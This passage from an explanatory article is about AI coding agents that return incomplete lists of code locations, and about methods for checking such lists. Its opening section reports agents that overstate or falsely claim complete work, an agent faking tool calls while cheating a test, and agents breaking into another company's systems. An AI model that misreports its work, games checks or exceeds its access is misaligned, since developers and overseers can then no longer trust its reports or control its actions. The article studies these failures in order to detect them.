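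The researchers say that they did not test whether training causes the false claims. The most direct support for a link comes from OpenAI, which they say attributed false claims by its o3 model to scoring that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained a later model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, but the newer GPT-5.6 models still hid or denied the gap in 94 per cent of their incomplete file reviews. The large differences between models in *Multi-Step SWE* could reflect training, but the models also differed in ability, and not all of them ran in the same agent program.

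An agent may also report unfinished work as complete because it judges the work by its own tests. In a project to build a page-layout program, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floating elements, which text wraps around. Only 2 public tests covered the layout of these elements, compared with 22 hidden tests. If an agent misreads the requirements and then writes its own tests, the tests will contain the same misreading. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs differed from failed runs of the same steps mainly in using an independent standard, such as an official test suite or the original program's behaviour. They cite individual cases but give no count, so it is unclear how many failures this explains. Some agents did not run tests. In one part of *AgentSWE*, four of six unsupported reports claimed that the code worked or that the agent had verified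 it, although the relevant code had never run in its final form.

When an agent compiles a list, it checks its work with searches instead of tests. If it checks a list of callers by searching for `charge(` again, it will get the same calls and may take this as confirmation that the list is complete. A similar problem can arise when a model reads familiar material. When Smyth and colleagues asked a model to check a faulty proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that every step was justified. They suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may have recognised the standard proof instead of checking the one it was given.

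Finally, the agent may know of the gap and not report it. The file reviews established that agents often had evidence of a gap in their context and did not disclose it, but not that the agents had drawn the right conclusion from that evidence. When Fable 5.1 decided that 11 flagged methods were acceptable, for instance, it knew about the warnings but apparently did not regard them as a defect. Showing that a falsehood was intended would require stronger evidence, such as reasoning in which the model notes that it skipped a folder and decides not to mention it.

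Agents sometimes falsify records. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. But those agents were trying to cheat a test that they expected somebody to inspect, which is very different from listing a function's callers. An agent can also claim that a list is complete without intending to mislead, and the missing items do the same harm to a developer who relies on it.

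### What developers of models publish about overstated work

AI companies now monitor this behaviour themselves. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, include scores for "false completion claims", according to Smyth and colleagues. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found when the model was used for coding.

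Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card by the company Digital Applied, cites the card's rate of dishonest code summaries as 4.6 per cent for Fable 5, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. In the file reviews, however, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the tests measured different things. A low rate of dishonest code summaries does not make the model's claims of complete coverage trustworthy.

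Yang and colleagues note that OpenAI's prompting documentation already tells developers to have agents report the commands they ran and the results. They argue that this is not enough, because in most of the false claims they studied, the agent had run a real command and then claimed more than its result supported.

### What an honest report contains

Yang and colleagues propose that an agent should state what it checked, under which conditions, what evidence supports its claim and what remains unverified. One agent in their study tested a plug-in only with a stand-in for the real program, then told the user that it should start normally, but it hung. They suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test and added that startup in the real program "remains to be checked".

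For the question about callers of `charge`, an honest report could look like this invented example:

```
Found 40 calls to billing.charge, listed in callers.txt.
Searched: all 812 Python files tracked by Git.
Method: text search for "charge", then a search for each
alias found in the import lines.
Cut-off results: one, repeated folder by folder.
Not covered: generated code in build/, and calls that pick
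the function by a name received while running.
```

A developer can act on every line of this. If the generated code matters, it needs another search, and if the project has a wrapper function that the method would miss, the developer can point it out. A general warning that the list may be incomplete is less useful, because an agent could attach it to every answer. Similarly, Yang and colleagues argue that the agent that reported seven new tooltips should correct the one wrong location and keep the others, since withdrawing the whole claim would hide real progress.

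It probably helps to ask agents explicitly what changes they have saved, what work is unfinished and what they have verified, as Chen and colleagues recommend. In ImpasseBench, agents could ask a person for help by filling in a form. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 of these requests. Almost all fully described the obstacle and the help needed, which the form had fields for, but 36 per cent described the agent's own progress incompletely.

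Telling the agent that an incomplete result is acceptable may also help. When the researchers added the tool and told the agent to use it for obstacles it could not remove, the share of runs that reached the step limit fell from 34 to 7 per cent. They measured whether agents stopped, but not whether the agents became more honest about gaps in a list.

An agent's statement of scope can be false. The file-review prompts asked for one, and most agents that had skipped files gave a misleading account. A developer can compare the statement with the trace, or have another model do so. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the trace, guided by their list of common errors. It found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they only asked the same model whether it could find any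 unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent.

Such a check can show that an agent never opened a folder it claimed to have searched, but not that a list is complete. If an agent searches only for `charge(` and reports that the search returned 36 calls, its report matches the trace even if the codebase contains 40.

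## Experiments on whether a second review finds missing items

A developer who doubts a list often asks the model "are you sure that is all of them?" or asks another model to review the list. This worked for the Cursor user with the 26 files, who knew the total in advance. Without a known total, the reviewer has to work out whether the list is incomplete and what is missing. Researchers have tested how well models do this with poems, word lists, clinical notes and code changes.

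### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

The highest average F1 was 71 per cent, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. On pull requests, the highest F1 was 40 per cent, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. Fu and colleagues also ran both models without reasoning and found that reasoning had raised Gemini's average by only 8 points and Claude's by 3.

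Three of the models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. The researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books into the poems and pull requests and asked the models to identify them. All three scored about 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86 per cent on pull requests. Their scores for deleted lines were 56.9 per cent lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which nearly all current language models draw on earlier text. Each token in the input has a key, a set of numbers that the model compares with what it is looking for at that moment. The model then takes in information mainly from the tokens whose keys match. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no keys, so there is nothing for attention to find. To test this idea, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. These are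 the F1 scores on pull requests:

| Model | Gaps not marked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 46.8% |

The improvement fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

A later result suggests that attention is at most part of the explanation. In *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent rebuilt the benchmark from a machine-readable description and ran it on Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 99 per cent on poems and 100 per cent on number sequences, but only 45 per cent on pull requests, where it listed many lines that were not missing. A deleted line leaves no tokens behind in either a poem or a pull request, so something else must make the pull requests harder. Current models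 may do better, since Claude Sonnet 4 and the models at the top of the leaderboard on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, all date from 2025.

The models were worse at identifying missing lines when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can restore several consecutive lines by continuing to copy, whereas scattered gaps repeatedly interrupt the copying. If the same is true of other lists, a nearly complete list may be the hardest to review.

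As Fu and colleagues point out, a simple program could solve all of these tasks by comparing the two documents. A developer who has both a model's answer and the output of a text search should therefore let a program compare them. If both files are sorted and contain one path and line number per line, this command prints every match that is missing from the answer:

```
comm -23 matches.txt answer.txt
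```

A model can write such comparisons itself, but it may get the details wrong. In one task from *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), agents with a command line had to list every missing translation in a project's language files. None of 140 runs produced exactly the right result. The task also prescribed a sort order and the layout of the output files, so some runs may have found every missing translation but failed on the format.

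### Reviewing lists with planted errors

A reviewer rarely has a complete original to compare a list with. Chen and colleagues, who ran the word-list experiments, tested this harder case with 240 synonym lists from WordNet, a database of English words. They showed each model a correct version of every list, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words removed. The model could propose words to remove and to add.

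| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words found | Words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The two smaller models rarely found the missing words, even though they added about one word to each list that was already correct. The 72B model found more of the missing words, but it also added more than five words to the average correct list. Some of these additions may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the errors.

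To rule out disputes over synonyms, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on 114 lists with an exact rule, such as "contains a double letter". This time the reviewer also saw all 15 candidate words. It found 64 per cent of the missing words and caught 94 per cent of the wrong ones, but it also proposed additions to 54 per cent of the correct lists and removals from 64 per cent of them. After subtracting these false alarms, its advantage over indiscriminate editing was 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing words. The 9-point advantage is too small to distinguish from chance.

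In most of their experiments, Chen and colleagues tested models without reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 wrote nearly perfect lists of this kind, so reasoning might also make a reviewer much better when it can see every candidate.

Repeated reviews may remove wrong entries without restoring missing ones. Chen and colleagues report signs of this from a school-assessment system they ran, in which a model repeatedly reviewed draft answer keys. Over successive rounds, wrong entries became rarer and omissions more common. The evidence is weak because the automatic grader that identified these errors repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts on such questions when rerun on the same items.

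### Reviewing code changes

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested reviewers on bug fixes written by an agent running GPT-5.4. Hidden tests showed that 101 of its 154 attempts were defective, and 76 of these had left out some required behaviour. One fix was supposed to make Django reject any value other than `True` or `False` in a certain kind of database query. The agent added this condition:

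```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
```

It looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the new code still accepts 1.

Reviewers who saw only the changed lines missed most omissions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted all nine fixes that had something missing, and GPT-4.1 caught 27 per cent of the omissions. Giving the reviewer the agent's full trace didn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, for instance, caught 17 per cent of omissions with the trace.

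The reviewing models caught far more omissions when the researchers told them what might be missing. The researchers deleted a branch of the code from each of 15 correct fixes and named the missing piece in the review prompt. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B then both caught all 15 omissions, up from 53 per cent and 7 per cent respectively.

In practice, somebody has to supply the name, and it may be wrong. When GPT-4.1 reviewed real fixes using automatically compiled notes that nobody had verified, it caught 91 per cent of the defects but rejected 86 per cent of the correct fixes. When Guo and colleagues instead gave it the results of the projects' official tests, it classified all 122 fixes in a separate set correctly. Developers don't have those hidden tests, and a substitute built from automatically generated tests and static analysis caught 76 per cent of defects but still rejected 66 per cent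 of correct fixes.

A claim that something is missing is therefore useful mainly if the developer can verify it independently. This is hard for a vague requirement in a bug report but often easy for a list of callers. If a reviewer says the list lacks the call on line 30 of `refunds.py`, the developer can open the file and check.

### Listing the facts before checking them

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, looked for a way to produce the names automatically. They studied AI systems that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. A second model, called a judge, compares the note with the transcript and flags errors. They built 500 pairs of notes that differ in one respect. In 298 pairs, one note lacks a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contains an added or altered fact.

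Fox and colleagues first tested eight designs for a judge that reads the whole note and gives one overall verdict. The designs differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge answered yes or no or gave a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. They measured how often a judge rated the faulty note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.50. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the faulty note had added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it had missing facts.

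Rewording the question helped little. Another judge, already used in production by the researchers, had a prompt that told it not to count omissions as errors. It flagged 16 per cent of the notes with a missing fact. Deleting that instruction lowered the figure to 13 per cent, and explicitly asking the judge to report omissions raised it to 26 per cent. Each version also flagged 12 per cent of the complete notes.

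Two methods worked better, and both replaced the open question with a series of specific ones:

- In the first method, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A further step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. A model then states for each fact whether the note contains it, and the system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.
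- The second method uses a single prompt, which tells a reasoning model to list the facts and check each one before it gives a score. An automatic prompt optimiser had written this prompt, but it only became useful when the researchers gave the model enough room to reason.

The table compares them with the yes-or-no judge that caught the most omissions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that half of all notes are missing a fact.

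| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | Chance that a flagged note is incomplete | Chance that an unflagged note is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% | 57% | 46% |
| Separate steps for listing and checking | 24.6% | 2.7% | 90% | 44% |
| Single prompt with reasoning, majority of three runs | 36.9% | 6.2% | 86% | 40% |

A flag from either of the better methods is worth following up. The lack of a flag is only weak evidence that nothing is missing, because it lowers the chance of an omission from 50 per cent to just 44 or 40 per cent. The method with separate steps names the missing fact and costs about 45 cents per note, while the single prompt returns only a score and costs about 5 cents per run.

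In further tests, asking the judge for a separate verdict on each fact helped most. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score rated the note with the missing fact lower 57 per cent of the time, again counting ties as half. Adding a list of facts to its prompt raised this to 63 per cent, and asking for the separate verdicts raised it to 79 per cent. More reasoning also helped, but a judge with both the list and extra reasoning reached only 70 per cent when it still gave a single score.

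The results also depended on how the researchers used the separate verdicts. When they averaged them into a coverage score, in which one missing fact among about 38 makes little difference, they caught 7.6 per cent of the incomplete notes in this smaller set. They caught 20.6 per cent, with the same number of false alarms, when they instead flagged a note for any missing critical fact.

Fox and colleagues built their test notes by listing facts, which may favour methods that also list facts. They had a physician review ten notes on which the method with separate steps and the best overall judge disagreed. Without knowing which method had given which verdict, the physician sided with the separate steps every time. This is reassuring, but the physician was a co-author of the study and ten notes are a small sample.

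### Asking about named candidates in code

"Is anything missing?" is a weak question about a list of callers, because it leaves the reviewer to think of what might be missing. A text search can supply the candidates instead. Suppose a search for `charge` finds 60 lines. A developer could then use a prompt like this one:

```
Below are all 60 lines in the project that contain "charge".
Give every line one of these labels:
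  CALL   calls the billing module's charge function
  ALIAS  gives that function another name
  OTHER  anything else
Return 60 numbered labels, each with a short reason.
```

1. checkout.py:14    charge(order)
2. invoices.py:3     from billing import charge as bill
3. robot.py:88       battery.charge(20)
...
```

The model no longer has to detect missing items, and the developer can easily see if only 59 labels come back. Each line labelled `ALIAS` requires another search, in this case for `bill(`. If a line alone is not enough to decide, the model also needs the surrounding code. Long lists of candidates are probably safer in batches, because the smaller models in the word-list experiments did much better when they judged one word per request.

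The same approach can work when the instances share no text. For the question about constructors that call overridable methods, a program can list every constructor in the codebase, and the model can judge them one by one.

The developer should ask for a verdict on each line, not each file. Both of the methods Fox and colleagues tested failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. The first method flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4. Something similar could happen with code if `checkout.py` contains two calls and the list includes only one. A reviewer who checks only whether the file is on the list would miss the second call.

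Checking for missing entries doesn't replace checking for wrong ones. The method with separate steps was worse than all eight overall judges at recognising added or altered facts, because an invented fact doesn't remove any real fact from the note. Labelling every search match covers both kinds of error for the lines the search returned.

These labels cover only the lines that the search returned. Incomplete searches were also GPT-5's main problem in the Wikipedia experiments by Ji and colleagues, so the search for candidates should be broad even if most matches are irrelevant.

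### From poems and clinical notes to code

The difficulty with omissions appeared in very different kinds of text, and also when Fox and colleagues replaced their main judge, a GPT model, with a Gemini model. So it is reasonable to expect that a model that only rereads a list of code locations will also be better at spotting wrong entries than missing ones.

The exact rates are much less likely to carry over, since they differed greatly even between the constructed clinical notes and 261 real ones. The method with separate steps flagged 52 per cent of the real notes with a known omission and 22 per cent of those without one, compared with 25 and 3 per cent for the constructed notes. The single prompt's rates for the real notes were 85 and 44 per cent. Real notes generally left out more facts, and some of the apparent false alarms may have been omissions that the earlier review of those notes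 had missed.

In some ways, code is easier to check than these texts. A text search can find every line that contains a given name, whereas no program can list every clinically important fact in a conversation or every synonym of a word. Code can also be harder to check, because whether a line is an instance may depend on several other files.

The biggest difference is that a coding agent asked "are you sure?" can search again with different words or look in folders it skipped. Reviewers in most of these experiments had no such tools. A second search is effectively a second attempt at the original question, and its value depends on whether it finds things the first did not.

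### Merging lists from repeated runs

If a developer asks the same question several times and combines the answers, the merged list can only gain correct entries. Suppose each instance has the same chance *r* of appearing in any one list, and the runs are independent. The expected recall of *k* merged lists is then:

```
merged recall = 1 − (1 − r)^k
```

If each run independently found 50 per cent of the instances, five runs together would find 97 per cent. Real gains are smaller because nearly every run finds the same easy instances and misses the same hard ones. For the 16 merged word lists from the 72B model, the same calculation gives a recall of almost 100 per cent, but the actual figure was 84. For the five bug-finding runs by Paina and colleagues, it gives 58 per cent, but they reached only 27.

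Chen and colleagues asked each model for a list ten times, with a setting that made its answers vary, and merged the results. Merging also collects wrong entries, so they tried to remove those by having the same model judge each candidate.

| Model | F1 of one list | Recall of ten merged lists | Precision of ten merged lists | F1 after the model judged each entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.17 | 43% | 7% | 0.13 |
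| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.23 | 55% | 10% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.19 | 52% | 6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.17 | 49% | 5% | 0.14 |

The researchers had predicted that this would substantially improve the lists, but F1 fell for three of the four models, and the 14B model's small gain was within the margin of error. Even ten lists combined contained at most 55 per cent of the correct entries. The models were also poor at judging their own suggestions, many of which were borderline cases.

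Judging merged entries should be easier in code, because the model can read each line and follow the function name to its definition. The low recall is more worrying for a developer, because ten runs that use the same search will all miss the same calls.

Runs that use different methods are more likely to find items the others missed. Fox and colleagues' two methods flagged partly different notes. The single prompt flagged at least one incomplete note in 77 of 112 consultations, and the two methods together did so in 84. By contrast, asking the same judge eight times and averaging its answers improved its ability to recognise an incomplete note by only about 4 percentage points. For code, one run could start from a text search, another could go through the project folder by folder, and a third could follow imports from the function's definition. The overlap between the resulting lists can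 also help to estimate how many items are still missing.

The merged list should include entries that only one run found. Majority voting helps remove wrong entries, but it also removes the instances that are hardest to find. If an instance has a 30 per cent chance of appearing in each of three independent runs, merging all three lists captures it 66 per cent of the time. Keeping only entries found by at least two runs captures it 22 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single run. It is safer to keep every candidate until a person, or a model given the relevant code, has checked that line.

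## Searches that can be re-run in place of a written list

A developer can ask a model for a search instead of a list. The model writes a pattern, command or query, and a program runs it over the codebase and prints every match. Models may be better at writing searches than lists. In the word-list experiments by Chen and colleagues, even small models wrote nearly perfect rules.

The kinds of search differ in what they can find. Here are five ways in which a project might use the billing module's `charge` function:

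```python
# checkout.py
from billing import charge
charge(order)                      # 1. directly

# invoices.py
from billing import charge as bill
bill(order)                        # 2. under an alias

# payments.py
from billing import charge
def take_payment(order):           # a wrapper function
    charge(order)

# shop.py
from payments import take_payment
take_payment(order)                # 3. through the wrapper

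# retries.py
import billing
action = "charge"
getattr(billing, action)(order)    # 4. by a name held in a string

# schedule.yaml
nightly_job: billing.charge        # 5. from a configuration file
```

Python's `getattr` looks up a function by its name while the program runs. In the last case, a scheduler reads the configuration file and calls whatever function is named there. Whether the third case counts depends on the question. A developer who changes the arguments `charge` takes may only have to update the wrapper, but one who wants to know which code can take a customer's money also needs to find `shop.py`.

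This is what to expect from four kinds of search, from the simplest to the most powerful:

| Use of `charge` | Text search for `charge` | Find references | Type checker, after a change to `charge` | Static-analysis query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `charge(order)` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. `bill(order)` | Only the import line | The import line and, with some servers, the call | Yes | Yes |
| 3. `take_payment(order)` | Only the call inside the wrapper | Only the call inside the wrapper | Only the call inside the wrapper | Yes, if it follows chains of calls |
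| 4. `getattr(billing, action)(order)` | Only the line with the string | No | No | Only if the tool can work out the string |
| 5. `billing.charge` in `schedule.yaml` | Yes | No | No | Only if the query covers the file |

### Text patterns

Text search is the simplest option, but it is the only one that reliably leaves a clue to all five uses. This command prints every line that contains the whole word `charge` in the files that Git tracks:

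```
git grep -n -w charge
```

The developer then has to follow up the clues by searching for `bill` and `take_payment`. The broad search will also return comments and unrelated code such as `battery.charge(20)`. The narrower pattern `charge(` would give a cleaner list but miss every clue to the alias, the string and the configuration file. Even the broad pattern fails if the program assembles the name from parts.

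### Find references

A language server is the program that gives an editor its knowledge of the code. Its "find references" function works out what each name refers to, so it leaves out comments and the battery. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared it with text search by having Claude Opus 4.8 list every call to each of five functions in the Requests library:

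| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Language server | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The perfect precision is not surprising, because the reference answers came from Pyright, the same language server that the agent used. It is surprising that the agent's lists still lacked a third of the entries. Xu attributes the low recall to the agent's lack of thoroughness, because recall was just as low with text search. If so, a program that saved the server's complete output to a file would have avoided the omissions.

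The language server's advantage over text search depended on the function's name. In Hono, a web framework with functions called `html` and `stream`, the language server raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.70. In Remeda, a library with more distinctive names, it made no difference. Xu tested only a few functions per project, so these figures are rough, but a language server is worth trying for a name as common as `charge`.

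A language server can also return an incomplete list without warning. Pyright at first found 1 of 14 references. Waiting 40 seconds did not help, but opening all the source files did. Another server, python-lsp-server, found only 5 of 15 references to one function. A developer should therefore let the server finish indexing the project and check its reference count against a text search.

The blog post *Why Coding Agents Still Use grep as Their Search Backbone* points out that language servers also cover only the file types they support. They leave out comments by design, which suits a list of callers but not a rename. When Xu had agents rename six functions across several files, agents using text search succeeded every time, while those using the language server missed a place in a third of the runs. Showing the agent the code around each reference halved the failures. One of the remaining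 misses was a comment that mentioned the old name.

### Compiler errors

A developer can also break the function on purpose and let the compiler list the places that no longer work. In many languages, it is enough to rename or remove the function in a scratch copy of the project. Python has no compiler that checks calls in this way, but a type checker can do the job. If `charge` disappears, the type checker may report only the import lines, so it is better to add a required argument:

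```python
def charge(order, probe):
    ...
```

Every call that the type checker can trace to `charge`, including `bill(order)`, now produces an error because it lacks an argument. The call inside the wrapper also produces an error, but `take_payment(order)` does not, so the developer has to make the same change to the wrapper. The string and the configuration file cause no errors until the program runs.

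The error list may be cut short, because some compilers stop after a set number of errors. It also covers only the code that the compiler reads, which can exclude code for other operating systems or processors.

### Static-analysis queries

A static-analysis query can combine several conditions and follow chains of calls. CodeQL, a widely used program for this, first turns the codebase into a database of types, calls and data flows. A query can then search for every function that calls `charge`, directly or through other functions, and the results will include the code in `shop.py`.

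*OwlPath* (2026) tested such searches on 37 questions about the structure of code. Simple string matching found none of the expected answers to questions about chains of callers, while queries over a graph of the code's relationships found 69 per cent. For questions about which classes implement an interface, the figures were 0 and 80 per cent. The string matching was a single search. An agent could have gone on to search for each caller's name, so the score of zero overstates the weakness of text search.

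### Text search and static tools on the Linux kernel

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, measured the trade-off between text search and static analysis on the Linux kernel. To find out which functions named in the kernel's comments still exist, they looked up 49,302 names with five methods. One used text search alone. The other four passed the files found by text search to a static tool, which checked whether they contained a definition or declaration of the function.

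The methods disagreed on 3,796 names, and annotators checked 200 of these by hand. In the table, each method's list consists of the names it accepted as existing.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search alone | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| Text search and Coccinelle | 97% | 79% | 87% |
| Text search and Tree-sitter | 95% | 56% | 75% |
| Text search and GNU Global | 75% | 42% | 61% |
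| Text search and Universal Ctags | 50% | 54% | 45% |

Text search accepted all 200 names, including the 90 that did not exist. Coccinelle, a tool for matching patterns in C code, rejected most of those 90 but also rejected about a fifth of the names that did exist.

These were the hard cases. All five methods were right about each of 100 other names on which they agreed. If that holds for the rest, Coccinelle was wrong about roughly 1 per cent of all 49,302 names and text search about 3.5 per cent.

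Coccinelle's misses were mostly functions that the kernel generates with macros, which are templates that expand into code before compilation. For example, the line `PAGE_TYPE_OPS(Buddy, ...)` creates a function called `PageBuddy`, although the line doesn't contain that name. Coccinelle can expand macros first, but this takes much longer and limits the search to the processor architecture selected for the build. Compiler errors also cover only that architecture. The test covered only function definitions, but macros can hide calls in the same way.

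A developer who needs every instance should therefore keep the matches that the static tool rejects and check them separately.

### How Merlin writes a query

CodeQL queries are much harder to write than text patterns. When Nazari and colleagues asked GPT-4o for CodeQL queries for their 182 questions, it got no results on 175 of them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 got none on 143, often because its queries did not compile. Their tool, Merlin, also uses GPT-4o but makes it test and revise each query:

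1. The developer writes a question and describes the columns of the table that should answer it. The model writes a small test program containing examples of what the query should find.
2. The model names the parts of the CodeQL language that it expects to need. Merlin looks them up in the documentation and tells the model which ones do not exist, until all of them do.
3. The model drafts a query. If it does not compile, Merlin returns the error messages with the relevant documentation, and the model revises the draft.
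4. Merlin runs the query on the test program. If it finds nothing, the model writes an auxiliary query to find out why, much as a programmer adds print statements to a faulty program.
5. Once the query finds something in the test program, Merlin runs it over the whole codebase and shows the developer the results and the query.

Nazari and colleagues illustrate this with a common mistake in Java. Calling `equals` on two arrays checks whether they are the same array, not whether they have the same contents. The developer wants to find every such call, and the model's test program contains three:

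```java
Object[] arr1 = {1, 2, 3};
int[] arr2 = {1, 2, 3};
int[] arr3 = {4, 5, 6};

boolean r1 = arr1.equals(arr2);
boolean r2 = arr1.equals(arr3);
boolean r3 = arr1.equals(arr1);
```

The first draft of the query did not compile because it used a class, `ArrayType`, that CodeQL does not have. The next draft compiled but required both arrays to have the type `int[]`, an array of integers. It found nothing, because `arr1` has the type `Object[]` and takes part in all three comparisons. The model then wrote an auxiliary query that printed the types on both sides of every `equals` call. The output led it to the correct CodeQL class, `Array`, which covers arrays of any type. In simplified form, this was the change:

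```
e1.getType().hasName("int[]")    // integer arrays only
e1.getType() instanceof Array    // all arrays
```

The final query found all three calls. But Merlin's test passes any query that returns at least one result. If the test program had also compared `arr2` with `arr3`, the faulty query would have found that one call and passed. Merlin would then have run it over the whole codebase and missed every comparison that involved another type of array. A developer can guard against this by requiring the query to find every example in the test program. It also helps to include examples the query should not find. *QLCoder* (2025), a similar tool for security flaws, runs each draft on code known to contain the flaw and on the repaired version.

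Nazari and colleagues measured what each part of Merlin contributes:

| Set-up | Questions with no results | Average recall per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 175 of 182 | 0.02 |
| With documentation | 142 | 0.16 |
| With documentation and compiler errors | 92 | 0.31 |
| Merlin, with test programs and auxiliary queries as well | 32 | 0.62 |

Half of the questions still produced no results after the model had received the compiler's errors. Some of these empty results may have been correct, since the reference tools also found nothing for 24 of the questions. But an empty result from an untested query does not show that the codebase has no instances.

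Models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, also have trouble with CodeQL. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) gave agents 50 tasks that each required changing an existing query so that it no longer raised a particular false alarm. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 each completed 14. Given a template for a similar change, they completed 28 and 31 respectively, and more than 90 per cent of their queries compiled. Giving the model a working query for a related rule therefore probably helps.

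### Wrong queries and vague criteria

Even published queries can miss most of what they should find. Sajadi and colleagues ran ten of CodeQL's standard security queries on Java projects with known vulnerabilities, and the queries found only 7 of the 81 vulnerabilities they were supposed to cover. The researchers had chosen the ten queries that raised the most false alarms, so others may do better. Each query ran over the whole project, so the misses were not caused by stopping early. Either the queries did not describe these vulnerabilities or CodeQL could not trace them.

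The researchers then added conditions that removed 409 of the 500 false alarms they had reviewed, but also 7 of 56 correct results. One of the conditions responsible for the lost correct results excluded code that appeared to belong to tests, examples or demonstrations. A developer might reasonably add a similar condition to a search for `charge` without noticing that it excludes a real call.

Writing a query also does not settle what a vague criterion means. Several of the ten queries look for data that a user controls. For 126 of the 500 false alarms, the researchers noted that only an authorised or privileged person could supply the data. A team that does not trust its administrators would want to see those results.

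### Calls that static analysis misses

A correct query can also miss instances because the database it searches is incomplete. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives an example much like the `getattr` call. A Java program stores the class name "Target" in a variable and uses it on the next line to load the class. OPAL, a static-analysis tool, recognises such a name only if it is written directly in the loading call. It therefore missed a later call to one of the class's methods and gave no warning.

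In Python, ordinary code can have the same effect. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, used the static-analysis tool Joern to look for functions in the program asciinema that could never run. According to Joern's data, 123 of 134 functions were unreachable from the program's starting points, but when they ran the program, 113 of those 123 functions executed.

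Many of the missing calls went through objects stored in variables. Others came from `with` blocks, which make Python call two methods that the code does not name. A few gaps had large effects, because everything beyond a missing call also seems unreachable. Adding four calls to Joern's data made 50 of the 113 functions reachable. A search for all code that leads to `charge` could likewise miss a whole branch of the program because of one missing call.

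The researchers picked programs on which Joern disagreed with a call graph made by hand, so the asciinema result is probably worse than average. In broader studies they cite, a tool called PyCG found 49 per cent of the calls that occurred when 39 Python projects ran, although most of its misses were calls on Python's built-in types. For 31 Java programs, the median share of calls found was 88 per cent.

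Developers can find some of the missing calls by recording which functions call `charge` while the project's tests run. This catches calls made through `getattr` and the scheduler if the tests exercise them, but it cannot rule out calls in code that the tests did not run.

Tools could also warn about their own gaps. Rafieian and colleagues had an AI agent trace missed calls to their causes in the source code of OPAL and two similar tools, then add a warning for each cause. On programs the agent had not seen, the warnings flagged 74 to 92 per cent of the gaps. For `retries.py`, such a warning could point the developer to the `getattr` line to check by hand.

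### How much structure an agent needs

Developers do not have to choose between an agent and static analysis, because an agent can use facts that a static tool has already worked out. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, tested this by adding comments to Python projects. A program wrote above each function which functions it calls and which ones call it, roughly like this:

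```python
# used by: take_payment, close_order
def charge(order):
    ...
```

Codex with GPT-5.1-codex then searched the projects for the functions that needed changing to fix a bug. The table shows how often its first five suggestions included all of those functions.

| Comments in the code | 274 tasks | 500 harder tasks | Extra input tokens, 274 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 83.2% | 61.9% | – |
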